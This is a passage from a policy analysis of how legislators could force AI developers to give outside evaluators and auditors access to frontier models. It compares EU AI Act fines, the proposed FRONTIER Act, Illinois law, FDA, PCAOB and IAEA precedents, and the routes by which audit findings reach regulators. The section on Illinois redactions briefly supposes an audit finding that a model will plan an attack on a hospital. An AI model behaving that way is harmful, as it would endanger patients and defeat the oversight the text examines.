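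A developer might also argue, as Anthropic could have done over Mythos, that the Act does not cover the model. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is still in testing, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. On that view, a developer could lawfully refuse inspectors access to an unreleased model, at least until it got out and affected the EU market. The threat of a fine is therefore weakest before release, when inspectors would most like to see a dangerous model.

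### The penalty in the FRONTIER Act

Unlike Article 101, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would set a low maximum penalty that rises with each day of refusal. A very large developer that fails to give its IVO timely access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of refusal counted as a separate violation. The same rate would apply to the yearly audit required of all large developers. This rate is a tenth of the bill's penalty for disobeying an emergency order.

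The bill does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer refused access to the weights, the test logs and two members of staff, the Attorney General might argue that this made four violations per day, while the developer would argue for one. The higher count could quadruple the total fine, and a court would probably have to decide.

Only a court could impose the penalty, after a suit by the federal Attorney General or by a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. Either could also ask for an injunction, a court order to comply. For a large company, the injunction matters more than the penalty, because a developer that defies it is in contempt of court, and a judge can increase the sanctions for contempt until the developer complies. The injunction therefore lowers h, the chance defined above that the fault stays hidden.

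A fine for refusing access depends on the Attorney General learning of the refusal and deciding to sue. An IVO may refer any violation directly to the Attorney General. The bill does not expressly give the ordinary yearly auditor this right, so an auditor who is refused access might have to rely on someone else noticing.

### The gap in the Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but the section on penalties does not mention it. Section 25 punishes a large developer that does any of the following:

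- fails to publish or send a compliant document that the Act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits;
- fails to have a third party perform the yearly audit;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Denying access to an auditor is not a listed violation.

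Only the Attorney General may sue, and would have to fit a refusal under one of the other headings. The best argument is that Section 25 requires an audit "as required by" the subsection that also contains the right of access, so an examination without the necessary materials is not the required audit. The case might also be stronger if the developer had promised outside assessors certain access in its framework, since breaking that promise would be a failure to follow the framework.

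The developer would have a good defense because it hired a qualified auditor and published the auditor's signed report. Legislators also left withholding access off their list of punishable acts, and courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly. The developer would probably win if the auditor had received most of what it asked for and lose if the auditor had seen almost nothing.

The outcome therefore usually depends on what the auditor does. If it resigns or declines to sign, the developer has no audit, and Section 25 clearly applies. If it accepts partial access and delivers a report, the developer faces little risk of a fine. The Act creates no private right to sue, so the auditor cannot use it to ask a court for the missing files. An auditor that wants to keep a paying client will be tempted to sign and describe what it reviewed.

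Section 25 also sets no daily penalty. Elsewhere the Act imposes a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the yearly disclosure statement, so its drafters had considered daily penalties. A developer that never allowed a proper audit would commit one violation a year. Over five years it would owe at most $13 million ($1 million for the first year and $3 million for each of the next four). The audit duty covers only companies with revenue above $500 million a year.

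### The cost of a 180-day refusal

The table shows the most that a developer with a yearly turnover of €40 billion could owe under each law for keeping an evaluator out for 180 days. The US amounts are based on one violation per day, and the Illinois amount also depends on a court accepting the Attorney General's reading. The percentages use the exchange rate of December 2025, when €120 million was worth about $140 million.

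| Law | Maximum after 180 days | Share of yearly turnover | Effect of a longer refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models (Article 101) | €1.2 billion | 3% | Ceiling stays the same, but the Commission weighs duration |
| EU, certain AI systems (Article 75c) | €1.2 billion, plus about €990 million in daily penalties | About 5.5% | About €5.5 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | $180 million | About 0.4% | $1 million a day |
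| Illinois | $1 million | About 0.002% | Nothing until the next yearly audit, then up to $3 million |

The developer earns enough to cover the maximum Illinois fine in about eleven minutes and the federal maximum in less than a day and a half. A refusal would have to last nearly four years before the total federal fine reached the European maximum.

To see how far these fines would deter refusal, suppose the developer's leading model brings in a quarter of its turnover, and a bad finding would take the model off the market for three months. The developer would lose €2.5 billion in sales. Assume also that the authority imposes the maximum fine in half of all cases, and that refusing has no other cost and permanently hides the fault. The developer would then gain by refusing an Article 92 evaluation if it thought the chance of a bad finding was above 24%. The threshold would be about 3% under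 the FRONTIER Act and about one in 6,000 in Illinois.

Lost sales overstate lost profit, since a company that stops running a model also saves the cost of running it. The injunction would make the federal bill tougher than its fines alone suggest. The Illinois fine would still be too small to deter refusal under any plausible correction. The European maximum might deter a developer that thinks its model is probably safe from refusing access, but not one that knows its model is unsafe.

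If the maximum fine for refusing access were higher than the maximum for substantive breaches, a company could no longer reduce its maximum fine by refusing an inspection to hide a breach. The objection is that some refusals are honest disagreements about trade secrets or security, and a company should not risk billions for asking a judge to settle one. A daily penalty handles this better than a higher lump sum because a short dispute costs little and a long refusal costs a lot. For models, the EU has a large maximum fine but no daily penalty. The federal bill includes a daily penalty, but the rate is too low for the companies it covers.

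### What earlier European fines achieved

The nearest precedents come from the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and sets separate penalties for refusing an inspection. The Commission may fine a very large platform up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking its main duties, but up to 1% for refusing an inspection or failing to answer a formal demand for information. That gap alone would make refusal attractive to any platform with a serious breach to hide, but the Commission may also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal. At the maximum rate, these would exceed the 1% fine after 73 days.

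On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X. It found that X had failed to give researchers access to public data, that its paid blue checkmark deceived users and that its advertising repository lacked transparency, according to the Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). X had restricted researchers' access without refusing it outright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer reach the data independently, and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles. Harrow's limit of fifty queries a day and advance approval of questions would closely resemble that procedure.

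The decision shows that the Commission will punish obstruction that falls short of a flat refusal, but the process was slow. The Commission opened its case in December 2023, and Arab News' *EU regulators hit Elon Musk’s X with 120 million euro fine* (2025) describes a two-year investigation. X then had 90 working days, or more than four months, to fix researchers' access. Spread over the two years, the fine came to roughly €165,000 a day for all three breaches. Access on that timetable is of little use for studying a live election or evaluating a model that its maker will replace within months.

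The fine was also smaller than observers had expected. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Elon Musk's wider business empire. Whether to count group revenues could also become a question under Article 101, which refers to the developer's turnover without mentioning its parent or sister companies. For a laboratory with modest sales inside a very large group, counting them could make the maximum fine many times higher.

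Larger fines on companies with a big European business may do more. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. By mid-September Google had changed its search results so that they no longer favored its other services. This is a single case that did not involve inspections, and Google also faced possible further penalties. But the fine was only about a quarter of one percent of the yearly revenue of Google's parent, so a company may comply after a fine far below the legal maximum if it wants to keep dealing with the regulator.

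Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French case also involved a refusal, since Clearview had answered only part of the regulator's questionnaire and ignored its formal notice. The French authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people in France, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and in 2023 demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview did not comply. Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. It had still not paid when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against it in Austria in October 2025.

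Daily penalties failed against Clearview as completely as lump sums, because neither works on a company with no assets to seize or market to lose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in a different position because they have European offices, staff and paying customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights from abroad and earns nothing in Europe is in much the same position as Clearview, so p is close to zero whatever the size of F.

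### Warrants and the US Constitution

American lawmakers cannot simply copy the European approach and fine a company for turning inspectors away, because the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and the Supreme Court applies it to business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector arrived without a warrant at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The agency had picked the firm through its selection process, not because of a complaint. The owner refused to let the inspector in. The Court sided with the owner and struck down the part of the statute that allowed such inspections without a warrant.

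It set a low bar for getting a warrant, however. The agency did not need evidence that the firm had broken the law. It could instead show a judge that it had chosen the firm under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria.

Three years later, in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court allowed warrantless mine inspections. Mining had a long record of fatal accidents, and federal law required inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Owners therefore knew that inspectors would come, how often and what rules they would enforce, and the Court accepted this regularity as a substitute for a warrant. Inspectors also had no right under the statute to force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to seek a court order, and the owner could object there.

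An AI statute could try to rely on *Dewey*, which leaves room for new and dangerous industries to qualify as closely regulated. The Court reasoned that nuclear power could never have qualified if a long history of regulation were required. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has hardly any federal regulation yet, so relying on the Court to recognize it as the fifth would be a considerable risk.

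*Patel* concerned a Los Angeles law that required hotels to show their guest records to the police on demand. A hotel keeper who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court held that, outside special cases, the government must give a business the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review such a demand before penalizing it for refusing. The inspection can still go ahead quickly, because an officer may guard the records while a judge considers the objection.

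The Fourth Amendment may apply to searches by an IVO or an auditor even though both are private firms. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules, because the government had done so much to bring them about. An IVO would hold a federal license, have a statutory right to a developer's records and report to a federal official, so a developer would have a serious argument that the IVO's searches count as the government's.

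The FRONTIER Act does part of what these cases require. The Attorney General would have to go to court to collect a penalty, so the developer would get a hearing before it paid. That also avoids the problem in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Court held that a federal agency could not impose fines for securities fraud in its own tribunal and had to give the defendant a jury trial. The bill's weakness is that it would count every day from the start of the refusal. The liability of a developer with an honest objection would grow by $1 million a day while it waited for the government to sue, and the developer would have no procedure of its own for getting a ruling sooner. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Court held that penalties heavy enough to deter a company from challenging a law in court can be unconstitutional.

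A short addition to the bill could fix this. It could allow a developer to bring its objection to a federal judge within, say, five days of a request, require a ruling within ten more, and start the daily penalty only if the developer disobeys the ruling. For inspections by government staff, it could set a neutral schedule, such as one evaluation of every model above the computing threshold within 60 days of release, and let a judge issue a warrant based on that schedule alone. Developers could then refuse without a fine for the first two weeks, which is a concession, but Congress could set a far higher daily penalty afterward because a judge would already have rejected the developer's objection.

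European law has a similar check. Where national law requires a court's permission to enter business premises, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may ask whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can enter only premises in the EU, and only to inspect AI systems under its supervision, so no European judge or police officer can get the Commission into a building in California to examine a model on servers there.

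## Consequences other than fines

Fines take time to reach a company that refuses inspection, and some companies never pay them. Several older inspection regimes therefore rely on other penalties. A drug maker that turns inspectors away can lose the right to sell the drug, and a company that withholds papers from its accountants can be removed from a stock exchange. Such rules raise C, the costs of refusing other than the fine, in the comparison p·F + C < q·L.

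### Treating the product as defective

US law bans the sale of "adulterated" drugs, such as those that are contaminated or badly made. In 2012 Congress added Section 501(j) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section also treats a drug as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in. The FDA does not need to find anything wrong with the drug itself. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

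The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) lists conduct that can trigger the rule, much of which stops short of refusing entry. A factory can limit an inspection by blacking out information that inspectors are entitled to see, deleting columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or halting production during the visit. Leaving an inspector in a conference room without documents can count as delay. AI developers could similarly limit an inspection by exporting test logs without the column that records failures, or by pausing a risky internal use of a model until the evaluators leave. The FDA may also treat a ban on photographs or on copying records as a limit on the inspection. By contrast, developers may forbid notes and copies under the Illinois law and in the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit.

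The FDA's warning letter *Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (2024) describes a five-day inspection of the Chinese drug maker's factory in March 2024. Managers blacked out the process settings in production records, closed one manufacturing room and forbade photographs of two filling machines, which were dirty and in disrepair although they were labeled clean. The company said it blacked out the records because top management required it to protect the information. When the inspectors asked for a list of corrective actions since 2016, the company gave them only the list for 2024. The inspectors warned that they would record a refusal over the records, the photographs and the closed room, and the company acknowledged each warning.

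On 20 August, five months after the visit, the FDA put the company's products on an import alert, which allows border officials to detain shipments without examining them. The alert was formally for manufacturing failures, not for the refusal. The warning letter followed in October and declared the drugs adulterated because of both the refusal and poor manufacturing. The blacked-out records counted toward both grounds. Without the settings, the company could not show that its process reliably produced a uniform drug, and the FDA listed this as a separate manufacturing violation.

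A separate import alert covers foreign factories that refuse inspection. According to the FDA (2026), drugs from a listed factory should generally remain subject to detention until the agency has completed an inspection. An importer can try to get a shipment released by providing evidence that the drugs are sound, which moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the seller. The FDA uses a private firm's inspection report only to help decide which factories to visit first, not as a substitute for its own visit.

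Refusals appear to be uncommon. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the FDA added 20 factories to the refusal alert in fiscal 2020, out of 209 additions to its quality-related alerts. The agency carried out 546 drug quality inspections abroad in fiscal 2025, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. If it still lists about 20 factories a year for refusing, that would equal less than 4% of its inspections abroad.

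Such a low rate fits the view that the threat works, but some firms refuse anyway, perhaps because they expect an honest inspection to shut them out of the market too. Redica's *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008*, a count by a firm that sells inspection data, found 12 warning letters from 2008 to 2016 that mentioned obstruction. Nine of the 12 companies went onto the alert for manufacturing failures, and three of those also went onto the refusal alert. At an Indian factory, an analyst began emptying unlabeled vials into the sink when an investigator asked what was in them. Obstruction often went with real faults in these cases, but the FDA writes warning letters mainly to companies where it has found violations, so the count cannot show how many refusing companies had nothing to hide.

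Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to take its model off the market as soon as it refused access. The large developer in the earlier example, whose leading model brings in €10 billion a year, would lose about €27 million in sales a day, roughly thirty times the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty. It could end the ban by letting the evaluators in. Even a developer that knew of a fault would gain little by refusing, because refusal would stop the same sales that a bad finding threatens.

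Cutting off a model would also harm its customers. When Anthropic cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, all users lost access at once. The FDA faces the same problem with medicines and has let in some drugs from banned factories to prevent shortages. A rule for models could first bar sales to new customers and give existing ones a few weeks to switch.

The harder problem is identifying the "product" when a company uses a model only internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. Section 501(j) works because a drug has to cross a border or reach a pharmacy before it earns money. A model can earn money and do damage without being released. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that auditors should examine internal use as well as public products.

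The U.S. House of Representatives bill partly covers models used only internally. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it extends the IVO's assessments to risks from internal use. It would also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, a form that lists its owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty is only $10,000 a day, but the rule applies to running a model, whether or not anyone buys it. Congress could create an equivalent of adulteration for internal models by raising the penalty and making the statement lapse whenever an IVO reported a refusal. Enforcement would still be harder than holding a crate at customs, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has really switched a model off without computing logs or an employee willing to talk.

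### Losing the stock market

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, the Chinese government kept PCAOB inspectors away from firms in mainland China and from much of the work of firms in Hong Kong. Legal action against the accountants had little effect. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding audit papers. The case ended in 2015, when each affiliate paid $500,000 and none was banned.

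Congress turned to trading bans after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, was found to have invented about $300 million in sales. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting accounting firms. The SEC then identifies the listed companies that use those firms. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares in the United States.

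| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | The Act becomes law |
| December 2021 | The PCAOB determines that it cannot fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong |
| March 2022 | The SEC names the first five companies |
| 12 August 2022 | Five Chinese state-owned companies announce that they will leave the New York Stock Exchange |
| 26 August 2022 | US and Chinese regulators sign an agreement on access |
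| September to November 2022 | More than 30 PCAOB staff spend nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing eight audits by two firms |
| 15 December 2022 | The PCAOB reports complete access and withdraws its determination |
| 29 December 2022 | A new US law shortens the three years to two |
| May 2023 | The PCAOB publishes the results: in seven of the eight audits, the firm had too little evidence for its opinion |

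The threat was probably the main cause of the change. Years of negotiation and the SEC's case had failed, but the Chinese government gave way within two years of the Act, when more than 250 Chinese companies stood to lose their American listings. In April 2022 the government had proposed dropping its rule that Chinese regulators should lead any inspection in China. But it had other reasons to compromise, since its economy was weak, foreign investors were selling Chinese shares, and the Luckin scandal had cast doubt on honest companies' accounts.

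The threat also drove some companies out. Five, including PetroChina and China Life, announced their departure two weeks before the agreement, and state-owned companies like these were likely to have some of the most sensitive audit papers. "Complete access" was therefore possible partly because companies that might have made it harder to grant were leaving. The seven deficient audits show that inspectors had been missing problems without access, though the PCAOB tends to choose riskier audits and had found similar deficiency rates on first inspections in other countries.

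The penalty in this case fell on the companies' shares, although the dispute was about their accountants' files. A law could likewise bar a developer from selling any of its products unless inspectors have access to its internal models. Regulators would then not have to decide what counts as the product when a model is used only inside the company.

The Act also put pressure on a government through its companies, an approach relevant to the June 2026 order that kept Mythos 5 from foreigners. The EU could bar a developer from the European market if its home government keeps European evaluators out beyond a fixed period, which would give the developer a strong reason to lobby Washington. The period would have to be weeks rather than years, and it would have to be counted per developer, because a company that replaces its models every few months would never reach a limit set for each model.

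A threat like this has to be believable, though. American investors who lost PetroChina could buy other oil shares, but European businesses that lost the strongest American models might find no equal substitute, and the US government would know that. A developer with little European revenue could also leave the EU market, as the state-owned companies left New York. The EU's existing powers to withdraw a model are a separate matter.

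### When the auditor gives no opinion

An accountant who audits a company's books normally gives an opinion that the accounts are fair. If the auditor can't get enough evidence, the opinion must reflect that. Under the international standard, ISA 705, the type of opinion then depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. If the possible errors are material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If they could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives a disclaimer, stating that they express no opinion. The PCAOB's standard is stricter if the client significantly restricts the audit, and the auditor should then ordinarily disclaim.

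The SEC's staff does not accept an annual report if the auditor qualified its opinion because the scope of the audit was restricted, or declined to give one. A listed company that withholds records from its auditor has therefore not met its duty to file audited accounts, and it may eventually lose its listing. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the records contained anything bad, or even learn what they were.

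The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how describing a limitation differs from withholding an opinion. After newspapers reported that Wirecard had invented sales, the company hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. On 28 April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm or rule out that much of the revenue from Wirecard's outside partners existed, because it had not received the necessary documents. Wirecard's shares fell 26% that day, but the company continued trading.

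On 18 June EY, the firm that audited Wirecard's annual accounts, refused to sign them because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. The shares lost more than 60% in a day. Wirecard's banks could now call in about €2 billion in loans that depended on audited accounts, and the company filed for insolvency a week later. Investors learned more from EY's refusal than from KPMG's report, since by then there were signs that someone had forged bank documents. The case is also a warning about relying on auditors, because EY had signed Wirecard's accounts for years.

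The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO roughly the position KPMG had. The IVO would have to describe any material limitation, but the U.S. House bill does not make a report with large gaps invalid. A developer could therefore satisfy its duty to undergo assessment with a report showing that the IVO saw very little. The developer might still face a penalty for refusing access, but only if the government sued. For the ordinary yearly audit, the bill does not require a list of limitations. The auditor must describe the nature of the information reviewed, and readers would have to work out what is missing.

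One clause would give an IVO a reason to insist on seeing the evidence. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it has verified fall short of acceptable safety, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't carry out. An IVO that approved a model without seeing the evidence would have no such defense. But the bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes a risk that makes accountants cautious.

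Congress could follow the SEC's approach and provide that a report does not count as an assessment if the developer materially restricted it. Each day without a proper assessment would then be a violation. The developer would have to satisfy the IVO, and a court would no longer need to decide whether each withheld file was reasonably necessary.

### Purchasers and insurers

An audit opinion can also matter to people with no regulatory power. Wirecard's loan contracts required audited accounts, so the lack of a signed audit opinion hurt the company before any regulator had finished investigating. AI audits have no standard opinion of this kind. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

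At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 is the highest level that current audits reach, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues set this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered.

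These levels would let customers act on a refusal. Suppose Harrow, the invented company from the earlier examples, lets auditors test its model but withholds its internal safety records. The auditor might still certify AAL-1, but not AAL-2. A hospital group that had asked for AAL-2 would exclude Harrow without reading the report or deciding whether Harrow had a good reason to refuse.

Losing even a small group of such customers could cost a developer more than the legal penalties. In the earlier example, a developer with €40 billion in turnover would lose €2.5 billion in sales from a bad finding, and the expected European fine for refusing was €600 million. If the developer knew its model was faulty, another €1.9 billion in costs, less than 5% of its yearly turnover, would be enough to make refusing unprofitable. The share needed would be somewhat higher, because some of the same customers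 would also leave after a bad finding.

Public purchasers are the most likely to start requiring audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defense. US federal agencies already do something similar for cloud services. They generally buy services that have passed a security assessment under a program called FedRAMP, often with an accredited outside firm doing the testing. Private customers are less likely to insist on audits. If only three or four companies sell the strongest models and all of them withhold the same records, a bank that insists on AAL-2 will have to go without those models while its competitors use them.

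Insurers have a better reason to ask hard questions because their own money is at stake. But an insurer that excludes harm caused by AI from its policies doesn't need an audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' outstanding requests about such exclusions, and to require AI companies that bid for public contracts to have explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer that had to provide that cover could demand a given assurance level before quoting a price.

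Insurance also matters for models that a company never sells, since the company can be liable when an internal model breaks into someone else's network. It works less well for the largest disasters, because an insurer may refuse at any price to cover losses large enough to be catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act. A very rich developer could also go without insurance unless a law or a contract required it.

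### Referral to a higher body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it can't punish a country that refuses inspections. Its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions binding on all member states. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the board can make this report without proof of diversion, if the agency is "not able to verify" that none took place.

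North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992. The country declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and satellite images suggested that it had hidden nuclear waste at two undeclared sites. North Korea called the sites military and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the source of its duty to accept inspectors. On 1 April the IAEA's board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report the country to the Security Council.

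On 11 May the Council passed Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and allow inspections but imposed no sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favor, while China, which could have vetoed it, abstained along with Pakistan. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

North Korea still did not open the two sites. In the spring of 1994 it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about how much plutonium it had made. A deal with Washington that October froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal postponed the disputed inspections to a later stage that was never reached. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear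 weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council imposed broad sanctions, more than thirteen years after the referral.

The referral drew the United States into negotiations that froze the reactor for most of a decade, which the IAEA couldn't have achieved alone. But it didn't get inspectors into the two sites. A referral depends on the higher body's willingness to act, and the Council's permanent members disagreed.

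A referral should work better within one country, because an American developer cannot leave the jurisdiction of American courts as easily as North Korea could announce its withdrawal from a treaty. A referral also does not depend on the company selling anything, so it suits a model used only inside the company. The earlier difficulty returns when a referral crosses borders. If European evaluators complained to the US government about an American developer, that same government might have told the company to refuse, as in June 2026.

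The IAEA's legal test is worth copying. The FRONTIER Act obliges an IVO to call for an emergency order only if it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and an IVO denied access by the developer may be unable to determine that. A duty to refer cases in which it "cannot verify" the model's safety would cover such cases. The fuel rods suggest that the law should also protect evidence. A developer could retrain or delete the disputed model while officials deliberate, so an authority that receives such a referral should be able to order the company immediately to preserve the model and its records.

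### Presuming the worst when the reason is security

When a company refuses an inspection, the FDA's rule treats its product as adulterated, whereas an auditor who lacks evidence and disclaims an opinion says only that they could not reach a conclusion. Whether the FDA's harsher presumption is fair depends on how often companies with nothing to hide would refuse.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 developers have a dangerous fault in their model. If 60 of them refuse inspection, along with 45 of the 900 sound developers, then 57% of those who refuse have a fault. That is nearly six times the rate in the whole group, so suspicion is reasonable. But if fear of theft raises the number of sound developers who refuse from 45 to 270, the share falls to 18%, and a law that treated every refusal as proof of danger would be wrong about four times out of five.

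An authority can change these numbers by removing legitimate reasons for refusing. Federal law protects the trade secrets that FDA inspectors see, so the Tianjin company's wish to protect its information was a weak excuse. A Chinese medical supplier that cited trade secrets in June 2016 was on both import alerts by 20 September. The FDA accepts conditions that make an inspection safe. For instance, a factory may keep an inspector out of a sterile area until the inspector has followed its gowning procedures, or insist on required safety training first.

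The equivalent for AI is to offer vetted evaluators a secure room. A developer that does this has not meaningfully refused access, even if the evaluator would have preferred a copy of the weights. If it refuses both the copy and the room, most of its security argument no longer holds, and it is much fairer to presume the worst. A third party should judge whether the room is secure and the tests are still workable, because both sides have an interest in the answer.

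Regulators can learn nothing about a model from a refusal if the law forbids every developer to admit foreign evaluators, since sound and faulty companies must all refuse. It would have been unfair to Anthropic to declare Mythos 5 defective in June 2026 because ENISA could not test it. But a hospital choosing a model at that time would still have had no European test results to rely on. Accountants decline to give an opinion whenever essential evidence is missing, whether the client hid the records or a fire destroyed them. A regulator could similarly suspend new sales to hospitals and power companies until someone it trusts has tested the model, without finding the developer at fault.

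## How findings reach a regulator

Even if a developer gives an evaluator all the access it asks for and the evaluator finds a serious fault, no authority can act on the fault until someone reports it. Who reports a finding largely determines how soon it arrives and how much of it is missing. Illinois requires the developer to send the state an edited copy of its auditor's report. The FRONTIER Act would make reporting mainly the auditor's job. In the EU, a panel of scientists can warn the AI Office about a model, and companies that build on the model can complain.

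### Reports that pass through the developer

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, an auditor gives its report to the developer and has no duty to tell anyone else. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices may also ask for access to the report, but the statute grants that access "with redactions", so they would normally receive the copy they already hold.

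The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the same concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years. These are sensible grounds for editing a public document, because a full account of how to get past a safeguard would help anyone who wanted to try it. But the most serious findings fit these grounds best, so a state official could receive a long discussion of governance with the auditor's finding that the model will plan an attack on a hospital removed.

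Illinois legislators exempted any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so they apparently expected the state to hold complete copies sometimes. But they did not require developers to hand one over. The Attorney General could probably obtain the full text as evidence in a lawsuit, but would have to justify suing without having seen the redacted passage, which is the one most likely to justify the suit. Nobody outside the company has the job of checking whether a redaction was necessary. An official who suspected abuse could argue that an over-redacted report is not the "compliant document" the Act requires, but only the company and its auditor would have seen the missing text.

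The Act lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements, so an auditor that goes to the Attorney General on its own initiative might breach its contract. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit report, so a fault the auditor finds in its first week can go unreported for months.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses the same 30-day route for its yearly audit. It also usefully requires a developer that redacts a document it publishes to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would therefore have the full audit report. The federal Attorney General, who would have to bring any federal lawsuit, has a right only to the redacted version. The bill does not stop the Under Secretary from sharing the rest with the Attorney General, but it does not require it.

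### Reports straight from the auditor

An IVO, the bill's licensed auditor, would send each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. The developer could not delay a report or edit the government's copy, since the redaction rules apply only to the public version. It might still negotiate the wording beforehand, because the bill does not forbid an IVO from showing its client a draft. The IVO's lead assessor must certify that the report omits no material information, which limits what the developer could gain by negotiating.

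Redactions in the public version are subject to a check that Illinois lacks. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may compare it with the full text. The Under Secretary and the federal Attorney General can also demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials, which the developer and the IVO must both keep for at least five years. It is less clear whether state attorneys general can get the full report, because one clause lets them opt in to receive the IVO's reports, while another describes the copy that the developer sends them as redacted.

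Some findings cannot wait six months. An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining any of the following:

- an earlier finding that the developer was controlling catastrophic risk acceptably no longer holds;
- the corrections it recommended earlier would no longer be enough;
- something the developer told the government in response to an earlier report is inaccurate or materially misleading.

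All three triggers refer back to an earlier report. An IVO that discovers a dangerous fault during its first assessment has no earlier report to correct, so it could lawfully wait until its first regular report to disclose the fault. Adding a fourth trigger, for any serious deficiency that the IVO has not yet reported, would close this gap. In the meantime, the Under Secretary could demand a report at any time, but would need a reason to ask.

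The fastest route is for emergencies. If an IVO determines that a model falls short of acceptable safety in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Regular reports go to the Under Secretary, but the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before acting, so both should have the same information.

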